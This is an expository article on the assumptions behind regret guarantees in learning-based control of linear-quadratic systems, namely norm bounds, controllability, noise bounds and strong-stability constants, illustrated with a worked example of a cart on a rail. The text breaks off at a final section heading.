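# Assumptions behind regret guarantees in learning-based control: bounded dynamics, controllability and bounded noise

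## The control problem, the learner and the meaning of regret

In learning-based control, a controller must learn how a machine behaves while running it. The controller applies an input, measures the machine's response and adjusts, and its mistakes along the way add to the total cost. Regret is the amount by which this total exceeds that of a good controller that knew the machine from the start. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011) proved a bound on regret for one important class of machines in *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, and a large literature on regret bounds has followed.

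All of these theorems have conditions. Typically, the matrices that describe the machine must not be too large, the inputs must be able to steer it, the disturbances must stay within limits, and there must be a controller that keeps the machine stable by a definite margin. Anyone who wants to rely on such a theorem for a real machine has to check each condition, which is easier with some idea of how the proof uses it.

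### The linear system and the cart

Most of the theory concerns the linear system

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t).

The state x is a list of numbers describing the machine at step t, the input u is what the controller applies, and the noise w is whatever the model leaves out. The matrices A and B stay fixed. The simplest controller sets the input from the state using a matrix K, called the feedback gain, so that u = Kx. The state then follows x(t+1) = (A+BK) x(t) + w(t), where A+BK is the closed-loop matrix. Some papers write u = −Kx and therefore A−BK, which only reverses the sign of K.

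A cart on a frictionless rail, pushed by a force, is a small example that still shows most of the difficulties. Its state is position and velocity, and one step lasts 0.1 seconds, so

A = [[1, 0.1], [0, 1]] and B = (0, 0.1).

Each step adds a tenth of the velocity to the position and a tenth of the force to the velocity. Without control, nothing brings the cart back to the origin. The gain K = (−1, −1.5) acts like a spring and a damper, pushing against the displacement and the motion. The closed-loop matrix is then [[1, 0.1], [−0.1, 0.85]].

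Two numbers describe how a closed-loop matrix such as A+BK acts on the state. The spectral radius is the largest absolute eigenvalue, and noise-free states decay to zero exactly when it is below 1. For the cart it is about 0.93, so a displacement halves roughly every nine steps. The operator norm is the most the matrix can stretch a vector in a single step. For the cart it is about 1.005. If the cart starts at rest one metre from the origin, one step later it has the same position and a velocity of −0.1, so its state vector is slightly longer even though the cart is moving towards the origin. The gap between the two numbers is small here, but Cohen, Koren and Mansour (2019), in *Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators Efficiently with only √T Regret*, warn that a matrix with spectral radius below 1 can have an operator norm far above 1.

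### Quadratic cost and the Riccati solution

The standard cost of a step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q and R are positive definite matrices that weight the state's distance from the origin and the size of the control input. If Q is the identity and R = 1, the cart's cost at each step is its position squared plus its velocity squared plus the force squared.

Suppose now that A and B are known and the noise is random, independent from step to step, with mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate. The best controller is then a fixed gain,

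K* = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA,

where P solves the Riccati equation

P = AᵀPA − AᵀPB (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA + Q.

Without noise, the solution P gives the total cost of optimal control from state x, which is xᵀPx. With noise, it gives the optimal average cost per step, J* = σ² tr(P), where tr(P) is the sum of P's diagonal entries. For the cart, P is about [[18.3, 10.9], [10.9, 18.9]], the best gain is about (−0.92, −1.68), and J* is about 37.25σ². The hand-picked gain (−1, −1.5) costs about 37.86σ² per step, only 1.6% more.

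Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, note that a gain achieves a finite average cost exactly when the spectral radius of its closed-loop matrix is below 1. Such a gain is called a stabilising controller, and a system that has one is called stabilisable.

### Two meanings of regret

When the noise is random and the quadratic cost is fixed, the natural comparison is with J*. Over a horizon of T steps,

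average-cost regret = Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) − T·J*.

Regret compares the learner with a controller that knows A and B from the start. Many proofs assume only that the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values are no more likely than under a Gaussian. Part of the regret is due to chance, since even the optimal controller's realised cost can be above or below T·J* by an amount of order √T. This is one reason many of these theorems hold "with high probability" rather than always.

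J* has no meaning if the noise follows no probability law, or if the cost changes from step to step in ways nobody can forecast. For that case Hazan, Kakade and Singh (2020), in *The Nonstochastic Control Problem*, use a comparison made after the fact:

hindsight regret = Σ cₜ(x, u) − min over K in 𝒦 of Σ cₜ(xᴷ, uᴷ).

Here cₜ is any convex cost, which the learner sees only after it has acted. 𝒦 is a class of gains, and xᴷ and uᴷ are the states and inputs that K would have produced from the same start and under the same noise. So if the learner's early mistakes push the cart far down the rail, the benchmark's states are unaffected. The guarantee holds for every noise sequence whose vectors have length at most W, including the most harmful one.

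Low hindsight regret implies good performance only if the class 𝒦 contains a good controller. Fixed linear gains suit a fixed quadratic cost, because the optimal controller is one of them. *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2025) gives a simple case where they are a poor choice. There is no noise, and every cost has its minimum at a state other than the origin. Any stabilising gain still drives the system to the origin, where the cost is above its minimum. On the cart, if the costs are lowest when it is at rest at position 1, the gain (−1, −1.5) brings it to 0, while the same gain plus a constant input of 1 brings it to 1. A learner could match the best linear gain exactly in such a problem and still perform badly, so Hebbar and Langbort propose the best constant input as the benchmark.

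Both kinds of regret need a benchmark that exists and is stable. If the cart's motor is disconnected, B is zero, A+BK equals A for every K, and each random kick to the velocity persists forever. J* is then infinite, and the average-cost regret is undefined. In the hindsight version, the class 𝒦 is empty, so there is no minimum to compare against. Hazan and colleagues say that their guarantee would be trivial if 𝒦 were empty, and they give controllability (the inputs can drive the noise-free state anywhere in finitely many steps) as a sufficient condition for it to be non-empty.

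Stability alone is still too weak a requirement for the benchmark class, because a stable closed loop can settle arbitrarily slowly. *Online Linear Quadratic Control* (Cohen, Hassidim and colleagues, 2018) therefore restricts the class to strongly stable gains, which are stable by a margin specified by two numbers. Every stabilising gain has some margin, but the same two numbers must apply to the whole class, so a system can have many stabilising gains and none that meets the margin a particular theorem requires.

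Requiring a stabilising gain is probably stricter than necessary, at least when A and B are known. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026) treats a load-balancing network in which the total load never changes, so no feedback can bring the whole state to zero. Low regret is still possible because the total load is the same under every policy, including the learner's, so the learner never has to close a gap in it.

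### What sublinear regret leaves out

Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than T, so that the average excess cost per step tends to zero. The regret of the hand-picked gain for the cart grows linearly, by about 0.61σ² per step, and reaches about 6,100σ² after 10,000 steps (about 17 minutes). A learner with sublinear regret will eventually have a lower total cost than this gain or any other suboptimal fixed gain.

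The regret from a short unstable period can take a long time to average out. Suppose that a learner has the sign of the motor wrong and applies the gain (1, 1.5). The closed loop becomes [[1, 0.1], [0.1, 1.15]], with spectral radius 1.2. If the initial state has length 1 and its velocity is twice its position, which is the direction that grows, then after 50 steps, or five seconds, the state has length about 9,100 and the controller applies a force of about 16,300. That single step has a cost of about 348 million. Under the optimal gain, with noise of variance 1 in both coordinates (far more than a real cart would meet), a million steps, or more than a day of control, have a total cost of about 37 million.

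Better algorithms cannot remove this risk in general. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, show that for any learner with no prior stabilising gain there is a system on which the start-up cost is exponential in the size of the system, even without noise and even when a stabilising gain exists. This cost does not grow with T, so the learner's regret can still be sublinear. A sublinear regret guarantee can therefore hold for a run in which the machine wrecks itself in the first few seconds.

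### Three kinds of learner

An explore-then-commit learner first excites the system to estimate A and B, then controls it with the estimates. For the first step, Hazan and colleagues add random inputs of ±1 to the control from a gain already known to stabilise the system. A certainty-equivalent learner, such as the one Mania and colleagues analyse, acts as if its current estimates were true, usually with a little random noise on the input so that the estimates keep improving. An optimistic learner, which Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári introduced for this problem, keeps the set of models still consistent with the data and acts on the one with the lowest predicted cost.

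When the noise is random, the learner usually estimates A and B by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the summed squared error of the one-step predictions. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* that this works only if the data cover every direction of state and input. The formula for the error contains the inverse of a matrix built from past states and inputs, and that inverse does not exist if some direction never occurs. The burn-in time is the number of steps before the error bound starts to apply.

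Good control makes a system harder to learn. In the survey, the number of samples needed to estimate a in the scalar system x(t+1) = a x(t) + w(t) is proportional to 1 − a². A system with a = 0.5 needs about 38 times as many samples as one with a = 0.99, because each disturbance dies out sooner and gives less information about a.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020) give a sharper form of this conflict in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*. A learner that always plays u = Kx observes only the sum A+BK, and many pairs of matrices have the same sum. For example, under K = (−1, −1.5), a second cart with a motor twice as strong, B = (0, 0.2), and A = [[1, 0.1], [0.1, 1.15]] has the same closed loop as the first, so its records would look the same. Yet the second cart runs away without control, and its optimal gain is different. To tell the two carts apart, the learner has to depart from K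 occasionally, which adds to its regret. Simchowitz and Foster use this to prove that no learner can keep its regret logarithmic in T when A and B are unknown.

### Constants that exist and constants someone must supply

Theorems in this field often say "assume that the norm of A is at most β". That sentence can mean two quite different things.

Every fixed matrix has a finite norm, so the condition always holds if β only has to exist. Simchowitz and Foster's result comes close to requiring only this. It covers every stabilisable system, and the learner does not need to know the constants in the bound in advance. The guarantee's usefulness still depends on the size of those constants. For unit noise and costs normalised like the cart's, once the estimates are close enough, the extra average cost of acting on them is at most 142‖P‖⁸ times the total squared error in A and B. The cart's P has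 norm about 29.5, so the factor is about 8 × 10¹³. The bound therefore guarantees an extra cost below 1 per step only if the estimates of A and B are accurate to about seven decimal places. A real learner would almost certainly do much better than the bound, but the theorem does not prove this.

If the algorithm takes β as an input, then β is prior knowledge about the system that someone must justify before there are any data. Chen and Hazan's algorithm needs the horizon, the matrix bound β and two controllability numbers. It uses β to set the size of its probes, which grow with powers of 8β because each probe must outweigh the remaining effects of earlier ones. If β is too small, the probes are too weak to do this, and the theorem does not apply to the run.

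If a bound is set higher than necessary, the theorem still holds but gives a weaker guarantee. Cohen, Koren and Mansour require bounds on the cost matrices, the noise variance, the norm of A and B together, and J*, along with one gain known to stabilise the system. They call the bounds "rather mild". These are mild assumptions about the system, but the bound on J* appears in the regret guarantee to the fifth power. Setting it twice as high as necessary therefore multiplies the leading term by 32.

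Regret guarantees for arbitrary noise require a similar number of assumptions. *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2019) assumes separate bounds on the norms of A and B, a noise bound W, and a constant G that limits how steeply the cost can rise. Hazan and colleagues use G and W to set the learner's step size, and the stability margin to set the length of its memory.

Later work still makes such assumptions. A stability lemma in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) requires a norm bound S on the system matrices, noise that reaches every direction of the state, and a matrix A that is strongly stable without feedback. The cart does not meet the last condition because its A has spectral radius exactly 1.

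### The assumptions and the steps they support

Each assumption below supports a particular step in the proofs that use it.

| Assumption | Proof step that fails without it | Does the algorithm need the constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Some stabilising controller exists | The benchmark has a finite average cost, so the regret is a number | No, in Simchowitz and Foster |
| The benchmark gains share one stability margin | Old noise fades at a common rate, so the proof can ignore all but the recent past | Yes, for the memory length in Hazan and colleagues |
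| The learner already holds a stabilising gain | The state stays bounded while the learner injects random inputs | Yes, the gain itself, in Hazan and colleagues |
| The norms of A and B are at most β | Each probe outweighs the remains of earlier probes, so the learner can read off B, AB, A²B and so on | Yes, in Chen and Hazan |
| The system is controllable | A is the only matrix that turns B, AB, … into AB, A²B, … | Yes, two numbers, in Chen and Hazan |
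| The noise vector is never longer than W | The state stays within a fixed radius, which caps the slope of the cost | Yes, for the step size in Hazan and colleagues |
| The noise is random, with mean zero and light tails | Least-squares errors shrink as fast as the confidence set requires | Yes, the variance, in Cohen, Koren and Mansour |
| The noise reaches every direction of the state | The state covariance has an inverse, which the formula for the learner's gain uses | Yes, a lower bound, in Cohen, Koren and Mansour |
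| The noise does not react to the inputs | Averages of state times random input converge to B, AB and so on | There is no constant |
| The slope of the cost is at most G times the distance from the origin | A small error in the state makes only a small error in the cost | Yes, for the step size in Hazan and colleagues |

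## Measuring the stability margin that ties the constants together

A regret proof adds up the effects of noise over thousands of steps, so it must account for how quickly each disturbance fades and how large its effect can grow in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues' definition of strong stability, from *Online Linear Quadratic Control*, includes two numbers that describe these properties. The definition had become standard by 2022, according to *Rate-Optimal Online Convex Optimization in Adaptive Linear Control* (2022).

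### Strong stability

Write M for the closed-loop matrix A+BK. The gain K is (κ, γ)-strongly stable if its norm is at most κ and there are matrices H and L with

M = H L H⁻¹, ‖L‖ ≤ 1−γ and ‖H‖·‖H⁻¹‖ ≤ κ.

The matrix H is a change of coordinates. In the new coordinates, each step multiplies the length of a noise-free state by at most 1−γ, so γ sets a minimum rate of decay. The constant κ limits how much the change of coordinates distorts lengths, and so how far a state can grow in the original coordinates before it decays.

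The cart with K = (−1, −1.5) makes this concrete. When it starts at rest one metre from the origin, the first step lengthens its state vector slightly. Now measure the state by

(position)² + 1.5 (position)(velocity) + (velocity)²

instead of by its ordinary squared length. The starting state measures 1. One step later, with position 1 and velocity −0.1, the state measures 1 − 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.86. This factor is the same from any starting state, so the new length shrinks by √0.86, or about 0.927, at every step. That gives γ ≈ 0.073. For a state of ordinary length 1, the new squared length lies between 0.25 and 1.75. The ratio of these limits is 7, and κ is its square root, about 2.65. The norm of K is 1.80, so it fits under the same κ.

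### Every stabilising gain has such constants

Finding a suitable H is always possible. Choose γ so that 1−γ lies strictly between the spectral radius of M and 1, and let N = M/(1−γ). The spectral radius of N is below 1, so the sum

S = I + NᵀN + (N²)ᵀN² + …

converges. Multiplying S by Nᵀ on the left and N on the right removes the first term of the sum, so NᵀSN = S − I. It follows that xᵀSx gets smaller whenever N acts on x, and therefore that M shrinks the length √(xᵀSx) by a factor of at least 1−γ. Setting H = S^(−1/2) gives the decomposition, and κ is the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S, or the norm of K if that is larger.

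The proof by Cohen and colleagues differs in one detail, since it sets 1−γ equal to the spectral radius itself. This works for the cart, whose closed loop has two different eigenvalues. It fails for a matrix such as

[[0.9, 5], [0, 0.9]],

where every choice of H leaves ‖L‖ above 0.9. Their lemma is still true, because a slightly smaller γ always works.

The same matrix also shows that κ and γ are not unique. With H diagonal, γ = 0.01 goes with κ ≈ 29, γ = 0.05 with κ ≈ 51, and γ = 0.09 with κ ≈ 251. Guaranteeing a faster decay requires a larger κ, and the best pair depends on the formula that uses them.

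The values of κ and γ also depend on the method used to find them. Cohen and colleagues also derive the constants from the long-run behaviour of the system. If the noise has variance at least σ² in every direction, and the squared lengths of state and input add up to ν on average, then κ = √ν/σ and γ = 1/(2κ²) are valid. For the cart with the hand-picked gain, ν is the average cost, 37.86σ², so κ ≈ 6.2 and γ ≈ 0.013. These values are correct but much worse than 2.65 and 0.073.

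### Two conventions for κ

Papers define κ in two ways, and combining κ from one paper with a formula from another can give a badly wrong answer. In the product convention, used above and by Cohen, Koren and Mansour, κ bounds ‖H‖·‖H⁻¹‖ and ‖K‖. In the separate convention of Hazan and colleagues, κ bounds each of ‖A‖, ‖B‖, ‖K‖, ‖H‖ and ‖H⁻¹‖. They also write the closed loop as A−BK.

Multiplying H by a nonzero number does not change HLH⁻¹, so we can always scale H to make ‖H‖ and ‖H⁻¹‖ equal. For the cart, each is then √2.65, or about 1.63. This is too small to be κ in the separate convention, because κ must also be at least ‖K‖, which is 1.80. Measuring the input in units ten times larger turns B into (0, 1) and K into (−0.1, −0.15), and then κ ≈ 1.63 covers all five matrices. The choice of units therefore affects κ even though the physical system is the same.

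### A bound on the state

If the cart starts at the origin, its state is the sum of all the past noise vectors, each multiplied by M once for every step since it arrived:

x(t) = w(t−1) + M w(t−2) + M² w(t−3) + …

Since Mⁱ = H Lⁱ H⁻¹, the norm of Mⁱ is at most κ(1−γ)ⁱ. If no noise vector is longer than W, the geometric series gives

‖x(t)‖ ≤ κW (1 + (1−γ) + (1−γ)² + …) ≤ κW/γ.

In the separate convention the same argument gives κ²W/γ. A different starting state x(0) adds at most κ(1−γ)ᵗ‖x(0)‖, which fades.

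This inequality connects the assumptions. The matrices and the gain determine κ and γ, and W bounds the noise, so a larger κ/γ requires a smaller W to keep the state within the same bound. For the cart, κ/γ is about 36, so the state stays within a ball of radius 36W. If the rail runs five metres in each direction, the bound guarantees that the cart stays on it only if W is at most about 0.14. A gust that changes the velocity by 0.14 metres per second in a single step would reach that limit.

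The bound is fairly tight here. Constant noise of length W in the direction (2, 1) pushes the cart's state out to 20W, so the worst case is between 20W and 36W. The bound for random noise is much looser. Cohen and colleagues show that the long-run mean squared length of the state is at most κ²/γ times the total noise variance. With variance σ² in each of the cart's two coordinates, this bound is about 193σ², while the true value is about 22σ².

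The same constants bound how quickly the effect of a system's initial state fades. *Online Linear Quadratic Control* compares the learner with fixed gains, and its proof computes their costs as if the system had already settled into its long-run behaviour. The gap between the state's covariance and its long-run value shrinks at least as fast as κ²e^(−2γt). For the cart, it falls below 1% of its initial size after about 45 steps, or 4.5 seconds.

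### How wrong the model may be

A learner has only estimates Â and B̂ of the true A and B. If each estimate is within ε of the truth in operator norm, then by the preservation lemma of Hazan and colleagues, a gain that is strongly stable with margin γ on the true system has a margin of at least γ − 2κ³ε on the estimated one.

The proof takes three lines. The estimated closed loop differs from the true one by (Â−A) + (B̂−B)K. Using the same H for both,

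Â + B̂K = H [ L + H⁻¹((Â−A) + (B̂−B)K)H ] H⁻¹.

In the separate convention, ‖H⁻¹‖ and ‖H‖ are at most κ, and the error has norm at most (1+κ)ε. The extra term is therefore at most κ²(1+κ)ε, which is at most 2κ³ε because κ ≥ 1.

The argument also works with the two systems exchanged, which is the direction an engineer usually needs. An engineer can compute κ and γ for the chosen gain on the estimated model. If both estimated matrices are within ε < γ/(2κ³) of the true ones, the gain also stabilises the real machine. For the cart, κ ≈ 1.63 and γ ≈ 0.073, so ε must be below about 0.008. Hazan and colleagues require half of that, about 0.004, so that half the margin remains.

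How much caution does the lemma build in? If A is wrong by the matrix

[[0.04, −0.02], [0.02, −0.01]],

whose norm is 0.05, the cart's closed loop has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 and is no longer stable. So for errors in A the lemma is too strict by a factor of about six. Errors in B are another matter. An error of 0.008 in the rescaled B means that the motor's strength may be wrong by about 0.8%. In fact, K = (−1, −1.5) stabilises the cart with a motor of any strength up to nearly 14 times the assumed one, as long as it pushes in the right direction. Returning to the original units raises κ to 1.80 and lowers the limit on ε to about 0.006, but B has norm only 0.1 in those units, so the allowed error in the motor becomes 6%. Anyone who applies the lemma should try several choices of units before concluding that a model is too inaccurate.

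The rest of the proof by Hazan and colleagues needs far more accurate estimates of A and B than the lemma does. Their learner uses these estimates to reconstruct the noise, and the proof requires ε ≤ 10⁻³κ⁻¹⁰γ² to keep the reconstructed noise bounded. For the cart, that limit is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and it helps determine the length of the exploration phase.

### The 2011 condition on the operator norm

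Strong stability replaced a simpler and stricter condition. *Optimism-Based Adaptive Regulation of Linear-Quadratic Systems* (Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, 2017) describes the theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári as requiring the operator norm of the closed loop to be below 1. This is strong stability with H equal to the identity, so every noise-free state gets shorter at every step in the original coordinates. If ‖M‖ ≤ ρ < 1, the state bound is W/(1−ρ).

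No gain K, including the optimal one, satisfies this condition for the cart. The force acts only on the velocity, and the next position depends on the current position and velocity, so the first row of A+BK is (1, 0.1) for every K. A matrix's norm is at least the length of any of its rows, and this row has length √1.01, or about 1.005.

Changing units does not help either, because the first row still begins with 1 and its second entry stays positive. Only coordinates that mix position and velocity, like those used above, make the cart's state contract at every step.

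The matrix [[0.9, 5], [0, 0.9]] violates the condition by much more. Its spectral radius is 0.9, but its norm is about 5.2, and it can stretch a unit vector to a length of about 19 over nine or ten steps before the vector starts to shrink.

Faradonbeh and colleagues object that the condition excludes many systems with stable closed loops. They replace it with stabilisability, which the optimal control problem needs anyway. Their proof measures the closed loop by a constant η, which they compute from its Jordan form, the nearly diagonal matrix that a suitable change of coordinates produces. This constant is the product of the distortion from the change of coordinates and a sum of bounds on the powers of the Jordan form. The state stays within η times the sum of the largest starting coordinate and the largest noise coordinate.

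So η plays the same role as κ/γ and can be just as large. For [[0.9, 5], [0, 0.9]], η is about 970, while κ/γ is about 1,030 at γ = 0.05. These figures partly reflect how the system behaves, because constant noise of length W in the second coordinate drives it to a state of length 500W. Faradonbeh and colleagues have removed a condition that many systems fail, which is a real gain. But the number of steps their learner needs for a good estimate of the closed loop still grows with η², so their theorem has a poor constant for a system that fails the 2011 condition badly.

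### Why switching gains can go wrong

If every closed loop has norm below 1, a learner can change its gain arbitrarily often without losing stability, because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. Critics of this norm condition had to replace that guarantee, since a product of two stable matrices can have eigenvalues of any size, as Faradonbeh and colleagues point out.

The cart can show this with two perfectly good gains. One is the gentle gain (−1, −1.5). The other is the aggressive gain (−100, −20), with closed loop

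[[1, 0.1], [−10, −1]].

The square of this matrix is zero, so without noise the aggressive gain brings the cart to rest at the origin in two steps from any starting state. Suppose a learner repeatedly uses the aggressive gain for one step and then the gentle gain for two. From rest at position 1, the first aggressive step leaves the cart at position 1 with velocity −10. The gentle gain brakes too slowly, and the cart overshoots the origin. The next aggressive step leaves it at position −1.59 with velocity 15.9, which is the state after the first step multiplied by −1.59. The state therefore grows by 59% every 0.3 seconds. After 31 steps the cart is about 104 metres from the origin and moving at more than 1,000 metres per second, even though there is no noise and the learner uses a stabilising gain at every step.

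The learner can prevent this by holding the gentle gain for at least 32 steps after each aggressive one, so that each cycle shrinks the state. A single gentle step also happens to work here. In general, when the learner changes from a gain with coordinate matrix H to one with H′, the state's length in the new coordinates can be up to ‖H′⁻¹H‖ times its length in the old ones. Each step of holding the new gain then multiplies that length by at most 1−γ. Control engineers call the required holding period a dwell time.

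The alternative is to forbid large changes. Cohen and colleagues define a sequence of gains as sequentially strongly stable if each has its own decomposition H_t L_t H_t⁻¹ with the same κ and γ, and in addition

‖H_{t+1}⁻¹ H_t‖ ≤ 1 + γ/2.

Then each step multiplies the length of the state, in the current coordinates, by at most (1−γ)(1+γ/2), which is less than 1−γ/2, so allowing for changes of gain halves the margin from γ to γ/2. Summing the geometric series bounds the state by 2κW/γ once the effect of the starting state has faded. Cohen, Koren and Mansour use this lemma. With the cart's constants the bound is about 73W, and each change of gain may stretch lengths by at most 3.6%. The sequence of aggressive and gentle steps makes the state grow without limit, so it cannot meet these conditions for any κ and γ.

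Hazan and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the given stabilising gain fixed and learning only a correction, a weighted sum of recent noise vectors. Because the correction depends on past noise and not on the current state, it acts on the closed loop like additional noise, so the margin of the original gain is enough. The resulting bound is weak, however. With the cart's constants, their proof bounds the learner's state by 4κ¹⁰W/γ³, or about 1.4 million W, whereas the original gain alone keeps it within 36W.

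### Relaxing the closeness requirement

Sequential strong stability requires a learner's successive gains to be close, and the learner must estimate A and B very precisely to guarantee this. *Any-Time Regret-Guaranteed Algorithm for Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (Chekan and Langbort, 2024) measures the effect of this requirement by comparing two versions of an optimistic learner. Neither version needs to know the horizon T in advance, but both still need one stabilising gain and a bound on the size of A and B together. Each adds random noise to its inputs, with a variance that falls roughly as 1/√t.

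Before the main phase, the learner applies the gain it already has, plus random noise, until its estimate is accurate enough. The required accuracy depends on the Riccati solution P. Earlier optimistic algorithms required the user to supply a bound on P or on the optimal cost. Here the learner calculates a bound from its current confidence set (the models still consistent with the data) and ends this initial phase when the set is small enough for that bound.

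The version that enforces sequential strong stability has a regret bound proportional to ‖P‖⁸√t, up to logarithmic and dimension factors. To keep successive gains close, it must probe with noise whose variance rises steeply with ‖P‖, and the probing adds to the control cost. The other version requires each gain to be strongly stable but lets successive gains differ by more, and compensates by changing them less often. Its regret bound is proportional to ‖P‖⁶√t. For the cart, where ‖P‖ = 29.5, the second bound is smaller by a factor of about 870, ignoring the constants hidden in both.

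The learner builds a matrix V from past states and inputs, and the determinant of V measures how much information the data contain about A and B. The learner adopts a new gain only when this determinant has grown by a factor of 1+β since the last change. Under sequential strong stability, β = 1 is enough. The relaxed version sets β from its estimate of P, and for the cart β is about 7,000 if that estimate is close to the true P. By a rough count, the determinant grows like t^2.5 once the data outweigh the starting value of V, so the learner changes its gain each time the record becomes about 35 times longer, compared with about 1.3 times for β = 1.

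Chekan and Langbort use a parameter between 0 and 8 to set how close the gains must be, with 8 giving full sequential strong stability. The exponent of ‖P‖ in their regret bound is smallest at 2, so some closeness requirement is better than none. The regret rises because of long waits between gain changes if the requirement is too loose, and because of the probing noise if it is too strict.

The relaxed version has a lower regret bound than the strict one, but a weaker bound on the state. Both versions use κ = √(2‖P‖) and γ = 1/(2κ²) when the cost matrices are identities, which gives κ ≈ 7.7 and γ ≈ 0.0085 for the cart. The strict version keeps the state within about 1,800 times the size of the largest noise vector (including the probing noise), and the relaxed one within about 216,000 times. Neither bound gives much assurance that the cart will stay on a five-metre rail. The relaxed version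 also needs a much more accurate initial estimate, with an error of order κ⁻²⁴ instead of κ⁻¹⁴.

Certainty-equivalent learners avoid the closeness requirement in another way. According to Chekan and Langbort, the proof by Simchowitz and Foster finds a single measure of length that shrinks under all the gains the learner uses, much as one H would serve for all of them. This keeps the average squared state under control and leads to a regret bound with ‖P‖ to the power 5.5. Chekan and Langbort criticize the proof's explicit limit on the size of the state as very conservative. A brief spike in the state when the gain changes may destroy the machine even if the regret bound still holds.

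### Does strong stability add anything to stability?

Hebbar and Langbort call strong stability "merely a quantitative refinement" of ordinary stability and see little loss of generality in assuming it. They are right about which systems qualify, because the construction of S above gives constants for every stable closed loop, and a stabilisable system can be made stable by applying a gain first.

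The difficulty is that the constants then multiply the regret. In their own theorem, the price of controlling a system with memory, compared with a problem in which the learner can pick any state it likes at each step, is a factor of

4√(1+4κ²)/(3γ).

For the cart's closed loop this is about 99. For [[0.9, 5], [0, 0.9]], with κ ≈ 51 and γ = 0.05, it is about 2,700. The bound also contains the square of the largest state, which grows with κ/γ too. Other theorems are much more sensitive to κ and γ. The regret bound in *Online Linear Quadratic Control* contains κ¹⁰/γ^2.5, which is about 12 million for the cart.

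Taking the κ and γ that define the benchmark class from a gain already in hand can also exclude the optimal gain from that class. For the cart, the hand-picked gain gives κ = 2.65 and γ = 0.073. The optimal gain (−0.92, −1.68) gives faster decay but distorts lengths more, and at γ = 0.073 it needs κ ≈ 3.2. It therefore falls outside the class, and the guarantee no longer compares the learner with it. Raising κ to 3.2 includes the optimal gain but multiplies the κ¹⁰ in the bound of Cohen and colleagues by nearly seven.

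## Choosing a bound on the system matrices

An engineer can compute κ and γ only for a known gain and model. A learner that starts without a gain and model often needs its user to supply a cruder number, a bound on the size of A and B. Some theorems use β, a bound on operator norms, and others use S, a bound on the Frobenius norm of A and B together (the square root of the sum of all their squared entries). For the cart, this Frobenius norm is √2.02, or about 1.42, and the operator norms of A and B are 1.05 and 0.1.

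### Limiting growth and limiting the candidates

If the norm of A is at most β, the state grows by a factor of at most β per step without noise or control input. When the cart coasts for one second, or ten steps, its state can grow by a factor of at most 1.62. The bound over those ten steps is 2.6 with β = 1.1 and 1,024 with β = 2. A proof that uses only β has to allow for growth up to the bound, even though the cart's state cannot grow that much.

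The same happens while a learner applies poor gains. *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems* (Abbasi-Yadkori, 2012) gives the full proof of the 2011 regret theorem. The learner's model predicts the next state well on all but a few steps. On those steps, the state may grow by a factor of up to Ψ, the largest closed-loop norm that any candidate gain produces on the true system. The bound on the state contains (Ψ/Λ)^(n+d), where n and d are the numbers of states and inputs and Λ < 1 is the closed-loop norm that the theorem assumes. If candidate gains have norm at most C, then Ψ is at most S√(1+C²). If this is the only available estimate of Ψ, doubling S multiplies the factor (Ψ/Λ)^(n+d) by 2^(n+d), which is 8 for a system of the cart's size and 4,096 for one with ten states and two inputs.

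A bound also limits the set of candidate models. Without one, every pair of matrices is possible before any data arrive, including pairs whose optimal cost is arbitrarily large. Abbasi-Yadkori uses S, together with limits on the gain and on the closed loop, to bound the Riccati solution P over all candidates. The proof needs this bound because each change of model changes P, and those changes add to the regret.

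### The confidence set

Write Θ = [A B] for the two matrices side by side and z for the state and input stacked together, so that x(t+1) = Θz(t) + w(t). The learner finds its estimate Θ̂ by least squares with an added penalty λ‖Θ‖², where the norm is Frobenius and λ > 0 is a constant of its choice. The penalty makes the problem solvable before the data cover every direction. Let V = λI + Σ z zᵀ, summed over past steps. The confidence set contains every Θ with

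tr((Θ−Θ̂) V (Θ−Θ̂)ᵀ) ≤ r², where r = σ√(2n log(√(det V / det λI) / δ)) + √λ·S.

Here σ is the sub-Gaussian constant of the noise in each coordinate, and δ is the failure probability the user accepts. The ratio of determinants measures how much the data have added to the penalty. With probability at least 1−δ, the true Θ lies in the set at every step. *Reinforcement Learning with Fast Stabilization in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Lale, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2022) uses this radius. In Abbasi-Yadkori's version, the noise term is larger by a factor of √n.

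One term of r accounts for the error from noise, and the other for the error from the penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero. In the norm defined by V, this pull is at most √λ‖Θ‖, because V is never smaller than λI. The true ‖Θ‖ is unknown, so r uses the upper bound S instead.

At the start V = λI and Θ̂ = 0, and the set is a ball around zero whose radius is S plus a noise term. Later the √λ·S term stays fixed while V grows, so its effect on the error shrinks like 1/√t. How long it matters depends on λ. Suppose the cart's noise has standard deviation 0.01 in each coordinate, and the learner applies K = (−1, −1.5) plus a random force of standard deviation 0.1. After 10,000 steps, with δ = 0.01, the guaranteed error in Θ is roughly:

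| | S = 1.5 | S = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.57 | 5.5 |
| λ = σ²/S² | 0.043 | 0.048 |

With λ = 1, the penalty outweighs 17 minutes of data, and an S ten times too high makes the guarantee ten times worse. Setting λ = σ²/S² instead makes the S term equal σ, and S otherwise enters only through a logarithm. *Fully Adaptive Regret-Guaranteed Algorithm for Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort, 2024) sets its initial penalty this way, with its own norm bound in place of S. It is therefore worth checking which λ the algorithm uses before trying to sharpen S.

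### The optimistic choice

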